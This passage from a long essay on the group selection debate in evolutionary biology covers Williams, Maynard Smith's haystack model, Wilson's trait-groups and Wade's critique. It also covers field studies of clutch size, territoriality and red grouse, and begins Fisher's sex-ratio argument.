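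The theoretical argument is that selection between groups is too weak to contribute appreciably to producing or maintaining adaptations. Williams called selection at the higher levels "impotent". Parsimony cannot establish this claim, because it depends on quantities such as how often groups die out compared with individuals.

He also spent most of the book surveying traits that other biologists had explained by their benefit to groups, including sexual reproduction, the number of young that animals produce, insect societies, ageing and the regulation of numbers. He found no convincing biotic adaptation among them. Some traits served individuals or their families. He attributed some apparent altruism, such as caring for another animal's young, to misdirected parental behaviour. For other traits, including poisonous flesh, he judged the evidence for a biotic adaptation spurious or inconclusive.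 Poisonous flesh is puzzling because an animal that has already been eaten gains nothing if the predator avoids similar prey in future.

Williams concluded that biologists almost never need to recognize an adaptation above the level of two parents and their offspring. He said this conclusion seldom had to rest on parsimony alone, because specific evidence usually supported it. That is true when a trait looks designed for individual success and badly designed for the group. But his survey was not fully independent of the rule. Suppose a biologist examines ten traits and finds that six make sense only as individual adaptations, while four make equally good sense as individual or group adaptations. Under the lowest-level rule, the biologist recognizes no group adaptations. Yet the evidence doesn't settle the last four cases, and ruling out group adaptation there would also require the claim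 that group selection is weak.

Later admirers have sometimes merged Williams' rule with his view that genes are the proper level of benefit. Richard Dawkins, in a foreword that the Poetry Of Reality Team (2025) posted as *Foxes In The Snow*, says that Williams' book was the only one he insisted all his Oxford students read. He lists mistakes he thinks it corrects, such as the beliefs that old animals die to make room for the young and that territories exist to limit the population. Dawkins asks anyone who claims an adaptation to be ready to set out a strictly Darwinian path by which it evolved, which is close to what Williams wanted. He adds that the benefit must go to the proper level, which for him and Williams is that of the genes responsible. Under the lowest-level rule, however, biologists start at a low level and move up if the evidence forces them to, so the level is not fixed in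 advance.

### What would have changed his mind

In Williams' procedure, a biologist first works out a trait's function from how it is built and what it does. The biologist then tries to explain why the trait persists, starting with selection between alleles in an environment that includes the other members of the population. Williams expected this attempt to succeed almost every time. If it failed, the biologist could consider other causes, such as group selection or, he added drily, "even mystical causes".

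Williams thought this discipline would be useful even if his theory was wrong, and he expected biologists a generation later to find the theory oversimplified and naive. He compared it to the chemist John Dalton's atomic theory. People had speculated loosely about atoms since ancient Greece, but Dalton made six definite statements about them. All six turned out to be wrong or inaccurate, but because they were definite, chemists could discover the errors. Williams likewise wanted biologists to apply the simplest theory of selection stubbornly. Simple, plausible explanations would show the theory's strength, and where its best explanation was complicated and implausible, biologists would know they needed a better one.

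A single clear case could therefore have refuted Williams' position. Examples would be a herd with sentinels and decoys whose members were not close relatives and did not return one another's favours, or an earthworm with organs that benefited only the soil. He also proposed a test using the sex ratio, because selection within populations and selection between them should favour different proportions of males and females. This test did not depend on anyone's judgement of good design.

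## How strong can selection between groups be? The models of 1964 to 1978

Williams' claim that selection between groups is too weak to produce adaptations concerns rates and numbers, so biologists can examine it with mathematical models. Two years before Williams' book appeared, the British biologist John Maynard Smith published the model that did most to turn biologists against group selection.

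### Mice in haystacks

Maynard Smith (1964), in *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, answered Wynne-Edwards in three pages of the journal *Nature*. He considered a type of animal that refrains from breeding when numbers are high, and gave three conditions for it to spread, which Histories of Ecology's *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards [updated]* (2012) quotes:

- Groups must breed in isolation for a time, because selection eliminates the restrained type from any mixed group.
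- One founder or a few must start each group, or no group would ever consist entirely of restrained animals.
- A group that outgrows its food must not immediately move in on the food of its restrained neighbours.

He then imagined a species of mouse that meets these conditions by living only in haystacks. A single fertilized female settles each stack, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice leave and mate at random across the population, and the females settle new stacks. One gene has two alleles, one for docile and one for aggressive behaviour. The founding female and her mate supply four copies of this gene. If even one copy is the aggressive allele, aggressive mice replace the docile ones before the stack empties. If all four are docile, the stack produces more mice than an aggressive stack does.

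Every stack therefore ends up entirely docile or entirely aggressive, and a new stack will be docile only if both founders came from docile stacks. Suppose 60% of the dispersing mice are docile and the females settle 100 stacks. In 36 of these (0.6 × 0.6 × 100), both founders are docile, and the other 64 stacks turn aggressive. If a docile stack sends out 300 mice and an aggressive one 100, the next dispersal has 10,800 docile mice and 6,400 aggressive ones, so the docile share rises to 62.8%. But if the docile mice start at 40%, they found only 16 docile stacks. The next dispersal then has 4,800 docile mice and 8,400 aggressive ones, and the docile share falls to 36.4%.

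If *p* is the share of mice that are docile and a docile stack produces *K* times as many mice as an aggressive one, docility spreads only if *K* is greater than 1 + 1/*p*. *K* must exceed 3 when half the mice are docile, and 101 when one in a hundred is. Even when nearly all are docile, *K* must exceed 2. A new allele starts out rare, so docility has almost no chance of becoming established.

Docile mice do better if some females mate with males from their own stack before leaving. Taylor and Wilson (1988) report in *A Mathematical Model for Altruism in Haystacks* that a rare altruistic allele could never succeed in Maynard Smith's model unless nearly all females did this. That is true only if the benefit of altruism is modest. A rare docile allele spreads only if *K*, the number of mice a docile stack produces relative to other stacks, multiplied by the proportion of females that mate at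 home is greater than 1. If docile stacks produce 10% more mice, about 91% of females must mate at home. If they produce three times as many, just over a third is enough.

### Was the model fair?

Critics have often accused Maynard Smith of biasing his model against group selection. Histories of Ecology replies that he seems to have tried to do the opposite, since isolated stacks with a single founding pair are just what altruism needs. But his assumptions about what happens inside a stack were much less favorable to altruism. David Sloan Wilson objects in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 9 Anatomy of a Model Continued* that the docile allele is at the greatest possible disadvantage there, because a single aggressive copy always leads to a complete takeover.

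This assumption makes a large difference. In the same paper, Maynard Smith introduced the term "kin selection" for William Hamilton's theory of help between relatives, and he considered that theory a better explanation of altruism. According to Hamilton, altruism spreads when *bR* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient, and *R* their relatedness (1/2 for full siblings). Taylor and Wilson calculated *R* for mice in the same haystack, assuming that costs and benefits are very small and that the mice help one another only in the last generation before they leave.

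If the mice leave after one generation, they are siblings, and the benefit must be more than twice the cost. In a stack that always has 20 breeding mice, *R* rises to 0.66 after 10 generations, 0.88 after 40 and 0.96 after 80. By then the benefit needs to be only slightly greater than the cost. *R* rises because all the mice descend from the same four copies of each gene, and genetic drift (random changes in how common alleles are) eventually eliminates all but one. A long stay in the haystack therefore helps altruism in this model, although it ruins altruism in Maynard Smith's version.

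The two results differ because drift outpaces selection when costs and benefits are tiny, whereas in Maynard Smith's stacks selection eliminates altruism first. The real strength of selection probably lies between these extremes. Wilson simulated an intermediate case in 1987, and altruism became much more common once the benefit was about 1.8 times the cost. In stacks that grow instead of staying at 20 breeders, *R* stays much lower, at about 0.55. Taylor and Wilson add that altruism gains almost nothing if every group reaches the same maximum size, because an altruistic group then sends out no more mice than a selfish one.

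Gregory Pollock raised a different objection in 1989. He said that critics who attacked a theory of separate groups were attacking a position Wynne-Edwards never held, because the animals Wynne-Edwards had studied were spread continuously over the land and tended to stay near their birthplace. Histories of Ecology answers that Maynard Smith did not attribute isolated groups to Wynne-Edwards but argued that restraint would need them, because Wynne-Edwards had no other way of keeping unrestrained breeders out.

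### Why Williams thought groups were too slow and too few

Williams' arguments, which did not depend on the haystack model, began with turnover. Selection among individuals can act in every generation, but selection among populations can act only when populations die out or found new ones, and most populations last many times longer than their members.

Meanwhile, altruists decline within each population. If they leave 1% fewer offspring than their selfish neighbours, they will fall from 99% of the population to 1% in a little over 900 generations. If they leave 5% fewer, the same decline takes about 180 generations. A population that lasts several thousand generations will usually have lost its altruists long before it dies out, so its survival can't depend on them.

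Williams also thought that species contain too few populations for selection to sort them reliably. He compared a species of 100 populations with a single population of 50 diploid individuals, which have two copies of each gene and so 100 copies in all. He supposed that one allele had a selective advantage of 0.01, or 1%, and argued that chance would often matter more. A formula from Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, makes it possible to check this. If *N* is the number of individuals and *s* is the advantage, the chance that a single new copy eventually replaces every other allele is

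(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*)).

With *N* = 50 and *s* = 0.01, this is 0.0198/0.8647, or about 2.3%. An allele with no effect on fitness has a 1 in 100 chance, because each of the 100 copies is equally likely to take over. The same formula gives the other figures in this table.

| Effect of the new allele | 50 individuals | 5,000 individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% advantage | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| No effect | 1.0% | 0.01% |
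| 1% disadvantage | 0.3% | Practically zero |

Most new favourable alleles disappear in the large population too, so small numbers do not explain their low success rate. But selection favours good alleles over bad ones much more reliably in the large population. A favourable allele there is about 200 times as likely to take over as a neutral one, compared with 2.3 times in the small population, where even harmful alleles sometimes take over. Williams was therefore right that chance would interfere a great deal with selection among 100 populations, but over many new traits selection would still favour those that help populations.

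The result also depends on Williams' choice of a 1% advantage. If the advantage is 10%, a new allele succeeds about 18% of the time even among 50 individuals. Populations could differ this much, since some traits might double a population's risk of dying out. But his analogy treats each population like a gene copy, which is uniform and reproduces itself exactly, so it leaves out the problem that real populations change from within.

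Migration makes it harder for group selection to keep altruism common. In a large population of altruists, each arriving copy of a selfish allele with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of taking over. If one selfish migrant carrying two copies arrives each generation, the population will receive a copy that goes on to take over within about 25 generations on average. The takeover takes much longer, but only the death of the population or a reversal of selection is likely to stop it. Altruism can therefore stay common only if groups with selfish members die out about as fast as altruistic groups acquire such members.

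### The t-alleles of house mice

Williams accepted one case as convincing evidence of group selection in nature. Some house mice carry a t-allele, a variant of part of chromosome 17. According to *Mendelian inheritance of t haplotypes in house mouse (Mus musculus domesticus) field populations*, a male with one t-allele and one normal allele typically passes the t-allele to 80–100% of his offspring, instead of the expected half. This helps t-alleles spread even though many of them kill embryos that have two copies, and others make males with two copies sterile.

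If males pass on a lethal t-allele 90% of the time and only the deaths of embryos with two copies oppose it, the allele should spread until two-thirds of adult mice carry it. Around 1960, the geneticists Richard Lewontin and Leslie Dunn found that t-alleles were rarer in the wild than calculations of this kind predicted. They proposed that selection between groups explained the difference. House mice breed in small groups, so a t-allele can become very common in one of them by chance. If all the males in a group are sterile, the group dies out and its t-alleles disappear with it.

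This case meets the conditions that Williams considered so unlikely. Each group has only a handful of mice, drift quickly makes groups different, and a single gene can destroy a group within a generation or two. Williams did not think the case could be generalized to complex traits. Wynne-Edwards's starlings would need displays, an ability to judge the size of a roost and a tendency to leave when it was too large. Selection between groups would have to favour many alleles for these abilities, each making only a small difference to a group's survival, while selection within groups worked against them. The t-alleles show at most that group selection can make a harmful allele less common, since it has not produced a group adaptation in these mice.

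Later research has made even this case less secure. Female house mice often mate with several males, and the sperm of t-carrying males compete poorly against other males' sperm. In one wild population, only about one mouse in ten carried the t-allele, and *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* attributes this low frequency to sperm competition. This explanation requires no groups to die out, so under Williams' lowest-level rule it is preferable wherever it is sufficient. Small groups may still sometimes lose all their fertile males, but the rarity of t-alleles is no longer good evidence that they do.

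### Groups that last for part of a life

In the early 1970s, several biologists modelled a process close to the one Wynne-Edwards had described, with small groups that stay in one place and exchange few migrants. In *A Theory of Group Selection*, a short 1975 paper reprinted in his doctoral thesis (Wilson 1976), Wilson accepted that this process could work but said that the necessary conditions are rare in nature. He thought the biologists had chosen the wrong kind of group.

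A caterpillar lives on one plant or a few, but as a butterfly it may cross whole fields. The insects that can mate with one another may therefore occupy a large area, even though each competes for food with only a few others as a caterpillar. Wilson called the smaller set a trait-group, meaning the individuals whose fitness a trait affects. Trait-groups form again in every generation, so altruists do not have to survive for centuries among selfish neighbours, and no group has to consist entirely of altruists. In Wilson's view, Maynard Smith had come close to this idea but still believed that drift must first produce some purely altruistic groups.

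Suppose a trait changes its bearer's fitness by *d* and the fitness of every other member of the group by *r*. The group has *N* members, and for simplicity each has one copy of the gene.

- In a single group, the trait spreads if *d* > *r*, because an altruist, as in the earlier two-group example, receives no help from itself.
- The group as a whole gains if *d* + (*N* − 1)*r* > 0.
- If the population consists of many groups that form at random, the trait spreads if *d* > 0. On average, altruists and selfish individuals have equally helpful neighbours, so the only difference left is the trait's effect on its own bearer.

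If an animal's behaviour gives it 1 extra offspring but gives each of its nine neighbours 2, the behaviour disappears from a single isolated group. It spreads in a population of randomly formed groups, because the animal still has more offspring than it would without the behaviour. Biologists call this weak altruism. In strong altruism, the behaviour reduces the animal's own number of offspring (*d* is negative), as when a monkey's alarm call endangers the caller, and random grouping is not enough for it to spread. Bergstrom (2002) reaches a similar conclusion in *Evolution of Social Behavior* using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish but all do better if everyone cooperates. Selfishness wins if the groups form at random, though cooperation can survive in some other models.

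Strong altruism can spread only if altruists live together more often than they would by chance. In Wilson's example, female insects arrive at a feeding site at random and each lays five eggs. The larvae mix freely and help all their neighbours equally, without needing to recognize their siblings. Under the model's simple inheritance, each altruistic larva has four altruistic siblings nearby, so the trait can spread if it lowers the larva's own fitness by less than 4*r*.

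This limit equals the total benefit the larva gives its siblings, which is how Hamilton would have calculated it. Wilson conceded in his thesis that at its strongest his process was "conceptually identical to kin selection" and could explain no trait that kin selection could not. He still thought it showed that such traits could evolve in more situations than biologists had realized.

### Five assumptions against group selection

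In 1978 the population biologist Michael Wade published a critical review of the existing models of group selection. He found that they shared several assumptions that made group selection look weak from the start, and his own experiments with flour beetles had given him reason to doubt them. He identified five:

- A single gene determines how a trait affects the survival or output of a population.
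- All populations send migrants into a common pool, and the founders of each new population come from this pool at random.
- A population's contribution to the pool does not depend on its size.
- Populations differ genetically mainly because of drift or because their founders happened to differ.
- Individual selection and group selection work in opposite directions.

The common pool especially weakens selection between groups, because new groups then do not resemble the groups that produced them. Suppose each new group has ten founders and half the animals in the pool are altruists. Only about one new group in eighteen will have eight or more altruists. If the founders all come from a single group in which 80% are altruists, about two new groups in three will. Successful altruistic groups can then produce other altruistic groups, so groups still differ in the next round and selection can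 act on those differences.

The assumption about population size matters for a similar reason. If an altruistic population grows larger but sends out no more migrants than a selfish one, its size gives altruism no advantage. Earlier modellers had to look for a benefit to groups mostly in lower rates of extinction, which brought back Williams' problem of slow turnover. If larger groups send out more migrants, selection between groups can act every time the animals disperse, even if no group dies out.

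The single-gene assumption leaves out the combined effects that several genes can have on how animals interact, which may make groups differ more than a change in one gene would. Relatives who settle together can also create larger differences between groups than random founding would. Assuming that individual and group selection oppose each other is reasonable in a model of altruism, but it excludes traits that help both individuals and groups, which group selection may cause to spread faster.

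Without Wade's five assumptions, Williams' general claim that selection above the individual is impotent no longer follows from the models. The strength of this selection depends on how groups form, how much they differ and how they contribute to the next generation. But selfish individuals still outreproduce altruists within every mixed group, and strong altruism still cannot spread if groups form at random. Williams' arguments about turnover and migration also remain strong against group selection among the lasting local populations that Wynne-Edwards had in mind.

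## Do animals limit their own numbers? Field evidence since 1964

Wynne-Edwards and his critics agreed on much of what animals do. Birds often lay fewer eggs than they could, many healthy adults do not breed, and an animal that loses a contest usually leaves before the fight turns deadly. They disagreed about what would happen to an animal that behaved otherwise. In Wynne-Edwards's theory, an unrestrained animal would leave more descendants than its neighbours, at the group's expense, whereas it would leave fewer if individual selection had produced the restraint. Field biologists can sometimes test this, for example by giving birds extra chicks and counting the survivors.

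### Lack's hypothesis and the Oxford swifts

In the 1940s, many biologists thought that birds laid few enough eggs to keep the species from overusing its food. Lack proposed instead that selection favours the clutch size (the number of eggs laid for one brood) that yields the most surviving young. Godfray, Partridge and Harvey (1991), in *Clutch Size*, date the modern study of the subject from this idea. Lack thought that food set the limit in species whose parents feed the nestlings. Each extra chick reduces the others' share, so beyond some number an extra egg means fewer survivors.

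Lack studied swifts in the tower of Oxford's University Museum. Swifts feed their young on flying insects, which are scarce in cold, wet weather. According to *The Breeding Biology of the Swift Apus apus*, broods of two did better than broods of three in three bad summers but worse in two good ones. *Further Notes on the Breeding Biology of the Swift Apus apus* (1956) reports that the birds also laid fewer clutches of three in cold weather. Swifts almost never lay four eggs, so the Oxford biologists made broods of four themselves. A University of Maryland lecture slide, *Stabilizing selection*, which credits Lack, gives an average of 1.92 survivors for two eggs, 2.60 for three and 1.80 for four.

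In 1964 *Nature* published an exchange about the Oxford swifts. *Survival of Young Swifts in Relation to Brood-size* (Perrins, 1964) began by quoting Wynne-Edwards, who had complained that biologists rejected group selection because they assumed that natural selection must always promote individual fecundity. Wynne-Edwards replied that the swifts had laid clutches of one, two and three in the proportions 24:61:15. If a quarter of the birds laid a single egg when most pairs could raise two chicks, that would look like restraint. But *Significance of Clutch-size in Swift and Grouse* (Lack, 1964) pointed out that Wynne-Edwards had mistaken counts of chicks for counts of eggs. Most broods of one existed because biologists had altered the brood or eggs had failed to hatch.

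In a later experiment in the same tower, Martins and Wright (1993, *Patterns of food allocation between parent and young under differing weather conditions*) measured how a large brood affects the parents. They randomly assigned broods of one, two or three chicks to 15 nests in each of two years. In the cold summer of 1988, parents with more chicks ate less and lost weight, and two of the five broods of three lost a chick early. In the warm summer of 1989, parents could feed three chicks without losing weight. A swift that always laid three eggs would therefore do well in some years and badly in others. The samples are small, but the results agree with Lack's counts.

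### Why birds lay fewer eggs than they can raise

Many other birds do not fit Lack's hypothesis in its simple form. Cronmiller and Thompson (1980) enlarged the broods of red-winged blackbirds, which normally have three or four chicks. Successful nests with enlarged broods produced an average of 3.9 young, compared with 2.3 in the control nests and 2.6 in nests left alone. Vander Werf (1992) combined 42 independent studies of this kind in *Lack's Clutch Size Hypothesis* and found that parents generally fledged more young from enlarged broods than from normal ones. On its own, this is what Wynne-Edwards would have predicted, because the birds seem to lay fewer eggs than they could raise.

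But a fledgling adds to its parents' descendants only if it survives to breed. Pettifor et al. (2001), in *The individual optimization of fitness*, followed 1,392 great tit nests over ten years and changed the number of chicks in 575 of them. Nests with at least two extra young fledged an average of 10.96, compared with 8.68 in nests kept within one chick of the original clutch size. The extra young left the nest lighter, however, and in no year did the enlarged broods produce significantly more recruits (young that survive to join the breeding population). The number of recruits peaked at 0.42 chicks above the original clutch size, which was not significantly different from zero.

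Pettifor et al. also compared birds that had laid different numbers of eggs but were rearing the same number of chicks. Those that had laid more produced more recruits. Birds that lay small clutches are therefore mostly in poorer condition or circumstances, and each pair lays about as many eggs as suits it. If birds with small clutches were laying fewer eggs for the good of the population, they should have been able to raise extra chicks successfully.

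Other studies give less clear results. Tinbergen and Both, in *Is clutch size individually optimized?*, ran a similar test on great tits in the Netherlands and did not find that each pair's clutch was the best size for that pair. Godfray and colleagues describe two earlier analyses of the same great tit data that reached opposite conclusions because they used different statistical methods. In some species, enlarged broods do produce more recruits, so if individual advantage limits clutch size in those species, it must do so through something other than the number of recruits per brood.

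In 1966 Williams raised one possibility, that a large brood reduces the parent's later breeding. Suppose a bird that lays nine eggs a year produces 1.0 recruit each season and has a 50% chance of surviving to the next. It breeds for two seasons on average and leaves 2.0 recruits. If laying eleven eggs raises its yearly output to 1.1 recruits but cuts its survival to 40%, it breeds for only 1.67 seasons on average and leaves fewer recruits over its lifetime, 1.83.

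Godfray and colleagues found that experiments usually detect some harm of this kind. Parents of enlarged broods may be less likely to survive the winter, lay fewer eggs the next year or fail to raise a second brood the same summer. In *Reproductive success and survival of swallows*, Thompson (1992) found that unaltered broods produced the most recruits and that parents survived better when he had removed some of their chicks. But *The optimal clutch size revisited*, a recent meta-analysis of parental survival in birds, finds that enlarging a brood reduces the parents' survival only modestly. Its *Author Response* notes that adding chicks after hatching leaves out the effort of laying the extra eggs, so these experiments probably understate the harm.

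Another explanation is that smaller clutches do better over a mix of good and bad years. Suppose a family of birds that lays large clutches doubles in a good year and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in a bad one, while a family that lays small clutches grows by a factor of 1.2 and then shrinks to 0.9. The large-clutch family has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.05. But after one good year and one bad year, it has fallen to 0.8 of its original size (2 × 0.4), while the other has grown to 1.08 (1.2 × 0.9). Boyce and Perrins argued that this effect explains why great tits lay fewer eggs than would be most productive in an average year. Godfray and colleagues thought Boyce and Perrins' definition of fitness needed more work.

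A biologist who can choose among several costs can find an individual-level explanation for almost any clutch size, so readers should be cautious. Ricklefs, in *Lack, Skutch, and Moreau*, adds that Lack's focus on food and on the contest with group selection obscured other causes. For example, Alexander Skutch had suggested that large broods attract predators. Still, each cost can be measured, and some studies have looked for one and failed to find it. The restraint hypothesis also makes a risky prediction, that birds would leave more descendants if they laid more eggs, and that prediction did badly in the largest of these great tit experiments.

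Wynne-Edwards expected animals to breed less as their population grew denser, and great tits do. But Perrins and McCleery (1989), in *Laying Dates and Clutch Size in the Great Tit*, found over 40 years of observations that great tits also lay fewer eggs when blue tits are numerous. Competition for food between the two species would explain this more easily than a convention that great tits use to count one another.

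### Territories and birds that do not breed

Territory was Wynne-Edwards's chief example of a conventional prize. If territorial behavior evolved by individual selection, an owner defends its territory because it gets food, a nest site or a mate there, and a bird without a territory waits because attacking an established owner would probably do it more harm than good. Biologists have removed owners to see what the waiting birds would do. When John Krebs removed pairs of great tits from an Oxford wood around 1970, new pairs took their places within days. Most came from nearby hedgerows, where great tits breed less successfully.

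Territorial behaviour therefore limits how many birds breed in the best habitat, as Wynne-Edwards claimed. The experiment alone cannot show why this behaviour evolved, because newcomers could also fill vacancies under a convention that capped the population. The answer depends on whether the excluded birds were giving up offspring they could have had. The hedgerow birds were already breeding in the best place open to them, and they moved as soon as they could do better.

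Many of the idle fulmars that prompted Wynne-Edwards' theory were probably waiting too. Fulmars usually do not breed until they are about nine years old and can live for decades, so a young bird may lose little by delaying. Competition for breeding places is also not always as harmless as the word "conventional" suggests. Starlings, his favourite example, sometimes kill one another over nest sites.

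### Submission, roosts and infanticide

In many social animals, low-ranking adults do not breed. *Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression* explains how this could serve the subordinate. If a dominant female can punish a subordinate that breeds or kill her young, selection may favour subordinates that do not try. The dominant then seldom has to act on the threat, so biologists may see subordinates abstain without any aggression. If they abstain out of self-interest, they should start breeding when the threat is weak, whereas restraint for the group's sake should continue.

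*Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)* reports that breeding by subordinate banded mongooses harms dominant females, which respond by driving subordinates out of the group. But the researchers found no evidence that subordinates refrain from breeding to avoid eviction. A pregnant female that is driven out can usually return if she aborts her litter, so she has little reason to abstain.

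The threat may work better in ants, bees and wasps. *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004) shows with models that policing can remove the incentive to breed selfishly, because a worker gains nothing by laying eggs that others will destroy. These colonies are families, so a worker that does not breed can also spread her genes by helping relatives. *A queen odour mediates reproductive suppression in a eusocial mammal* (Khallaf, Hart and colleagues, July 2026) identifies a scent by which a queen suppresses breeding in her colony. This explains how the others come to abstain, but not whether their response evolved because it helped them, their relatives or the colony as a whole.

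Evidence from communal roosts and displays is less decisive. A bird may join a roost for warmth or safety, or to learn where others have found food. If birds gather to learn about food, hungry ones should follow those that have found it, as cliff swallows do at their nesting colonies. If they gather to gauge their numbers, a large gathering should lead some to leave or forgo breeding even when they would do better by staying and breeding.

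Cliff swallows also destroy one another's eggs, more often in larger colonies. That could be population control that tightens with crowding, or it could happen because a larger colony gives each bird more nests to raid. Whose young die and who gains is better evidence. A male swallow that destroys a neighbour's eggs may keep the female sexually receptive and get a chance to mate with her. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, and the mothers then conceive sooner, usually by the new males. If this killing had evolved to limit numbers, it should not so regularly make room for the killer's own offspring.

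Some animals kill their own young. Burying beetles lay their eggs on a dead mouse, and lay about as many on a small mouse as on a large one. According to Godfray and colleagues, the parents then eat newly hatched larvae until the brood matches the food supply. This is very close to what Wynne-Edwards imagined for whole populations, except that eating some larvae benefits the parents' own surviving young.

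### The red grouse

The red grouse of the British heather moors is the best candidate for an animal that limits its own numbers. *Insights into population ecology from long-term studies of red grouse* (2014) reviews research going back to the 1950s that combined records of marked birds with experiments on whole populations. Adam Watson and Robert Moss did much of this work in Scotland. The cocks compete for territories in autumn and defend them through the following breeding season. Most birds that fail to get a territory die or leave before spring, but when Watson and his colleagues removed territory owners, birds without territories replaced them and bred. The autumn contest therefore helps determine how many grouse breed months later.

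Grouse numbers, however, rise and fall in cycles lasting several years. According to one hypothesis, cocks become more aggressive some time after numbers rise, so fewer young birds get territories and the population falls. Aggression then eases and numbers recover. An immediate response would tend to steady the population, but a delayed one can carry it past the balance point in both directions. A related idea is that cocks tolerate their relatives more than strangers, so aggression changes as families of neighbouring males build up and break apart.

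In *Territorial behaviour and population dynamics in red grouse Lagopus lagopus scoticus*, Mougeot, Redpath and colleagues tested the hypothesis on two moors. They gave cocks testosterone implants that made them more aggressive for three months in autumn. On each moor, they gave territorial cocks in a comparison area sham implants. *The effect of aggressiveness on the population dynamics of a territorial bird* (2003) reports that raising aggression reduced recruitment and cut breeding density by 50%. Populations that had been growing began to decline. *Experimentally increased aggressiveness reduces population kin structure* reports that the treatment also weakened the clustering of related males.

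This is strong evidence that behaviour can regulate an animal population, which many ecologists had doubted. *Socially induced red grouse population cycles* (2005) quotes Peter Turchin, who concluded in 2003 that all the well-supported explanations of population cycles involved feeding relationships between species. But he singled out the red grouse as a case where a cause inside the population might matter. Biologists had long treated territorial behaviour and parasites as rival explanations, but the University of Glasgow describes both as destabilizing grouse populations.

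The same results count against the idea that territorial behaviour evolved to regulate numbers. Wynne-Edwards needed a mechanism that kept a population near the level its food could support, but aggression in grouse helps to produce booms and crashes. Each cock benefits from fighting for a territory, because without one he will probably not breed, but he also benefits from limiting his aggression. Martinez-Padilla, Perez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2014), in *Experimentally elevated levels of testosterone at independence reduce fitness*, found that extra testosterone at the age when young grouse leave their parents lowered their fitness. The effect on population size can be a by-product of behaviour that benefits each bird.

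### Wynne-Edwards gives way and returns

By the mid-1970s, Wynne-Edwards was close to abandoning his theory. At a conference in 1977 he said that theoretical biologists generally thought there was no credible model in which group selection could overtake the faster spread of selfish genes. "I therefore accept their opinion," he said, in the passage that *Wynne-Edwards, Vero Copner* quotes from the published proceedings. He had not changed his reading of the field evidence.

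Wynne-Edwards soon changed his mind, and in 1986 he published *Evolution Through Group Selection*, which drew on twenty years of grouse research. He conceded that his first book had not explained how cooperators could match the fitness of freeloaders. He argued that they could because grouse tend to breed near where they hatched. When an outcast gives up and dies, it leaves food for successful neighbours, whose descendants will live on the same moor. Cooperators therefore leave their group's descendants both genes and an undamaged food supply. He had also come to think that individual and group selection often work in the same direction.

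In a *Book Review* (1986), the biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard replied that this was nearly Hamilton's theory of kin selection, since animals that stay near home live among relatives. She found the defence of the 1962 theory hard to take seriously because it did not even cite Williams' book. Wynne-Edwards insisted that only the benefit to the group could explain grouse territories, but she proposed that they could have evolved entirely by individual selection and protected the population from extinction as a secondary effect.

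West-Eberhard still admired much of the 1962 book. She thought that if Wynne-Edwards had built it on individual selection, biologists would regard it as a brilliant synthesis of social behaviour and population ecology. Wynne-Edwards kept defending group selection until his last article, published in 1993, when he was 86.

### Models in which restraint spreads

Computer models have since shown that something like Wynne-Edwards's mechanism can evolve. Werfel and Bar-Yam (2004), in *The evolution of reproductive restraint through social communication*, simulated predators or parasites that spread locally across a landscape and can exhaust the resources around them. An individual with no room left to reproduce gives off a signal. Its neighbours can evolve any response to the signal, including none, and they consistently evolve to reproduce less when they receive it. They also evolve to reproduce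 faster when there is no signal. The individuals that cut back still have room to reproduce, so they give up offspring they could have had.

Unrestrained mutants fail in this model because their offspring settle beside them. The mutants multiply at first, then use up the local resources and die out together, while restrained lineages survive elsewhere. The model has no haystacks or other fixed boundaries, which supports Pollock's point that Wynne-Edwards did not need isolated groups. It does still require that animals that ruin their own food supply cannot move freely onto their neighbours' food, which is a looser form of one of Maynard Smith's conditions.

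*Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection* (2015), a follow-up paper, includes a version of the model in which each offspring has two parents. Restraint evolves if the second parent comes from a nearby area, such as a square of seven by seven sites, but if it can come from anywhere in the population, the animals evolve to reproduce as fast as they can. Restraint can also fail to evolve when resources grow back so readily that consumers hardly affect their distribution.

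Local competition can favour slow growth in another way. *Clonal selection prevents tragedy of the commons when neighbors compete* (2012) models three species that prey on one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A species that grows too fast weakens its prey, and because that prey eats the species' own predator, the predator gains. When only one of the species can mutate, selection between patches removes its fastest-growing members and its growth rate settles.

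*Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (November 2026) presents the newest model, in which harvesting habits spread by cultural selection. It measures selection within groups and between groups separately. When each group depends on its own local resource, selection within groups works against restraint, but stronger selection between groups outweighs it, and the population persists. When all groups share one global resource, selection between groups also works against restraint most of the time, and both the resource and its consumers collapse.

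These models counter the claim, which Wynne-Edwards had accepted in 1977, that no credible model of evolved restraint is possible. They fit microbes, parasites and other organisms whose offspring stay close and live with the damage their parents do, but they fit his examples less well. A starling can fly to another district when food runs short, and seabirds from many colonies may feed in the same waters, so the young of birds that breed without restraint do not necessarily go hungry because of what their parents ate.

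## The test Williams proposed: sex ratios, and the case of virulence

Models can show that group selection could produce a trait, but not that it did. With Williams' sex-ratio test, biologists could find out by counting males and females, without estimating how often groups die out.

### Why individuals gain from an even ratio

Ronald Fisher explained in 1930 why most species produce about as many males as females, and Hamilton (1967) restated the argument in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*. Suppose 100 males and 200 females produce 600 offspring. Each has one father and one mother, so the average male has six offspring and the average female has three. A parent who produces sons will therefore have twice as many grandchildren per child as one who produces daughters. Genes for producing sons spread until the sexes are equally common, and then the advantage disappears. If females are the rarer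 sex, genes for producing daughters spread in the same way.

The argument still works if a few males do most of the mating. If ten males father all 600 young, the other 90 have none, but the average per male is still six. In *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, Sober credits this point to Carl Düsing, who published a mathematical version of the argument in 1884. Darwin's 1871 attempt had relied on monogamy, and he withdrew it three years later.

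Fisher added that parents should invest equally in sons and daughters in total, even if the numbers of each differ. If a son takes twice the resources to raise that a daughter does, selection favours one son for every two daughters. If more sons than daughters die during parental care, the average son takes fewer resources, so parents should have slightly more sons at birth.

Slightly more boys than girls are born. In 1710 John Arbuthnot, physician to Queen Anne, found that more boys than girls had been christened in London in each of 82 years. He took this as evidence of divine providence. Boys died more often, so the excess at birth left equal numbers of men and women at the age of marriage, which he thought kept the species from dying out.

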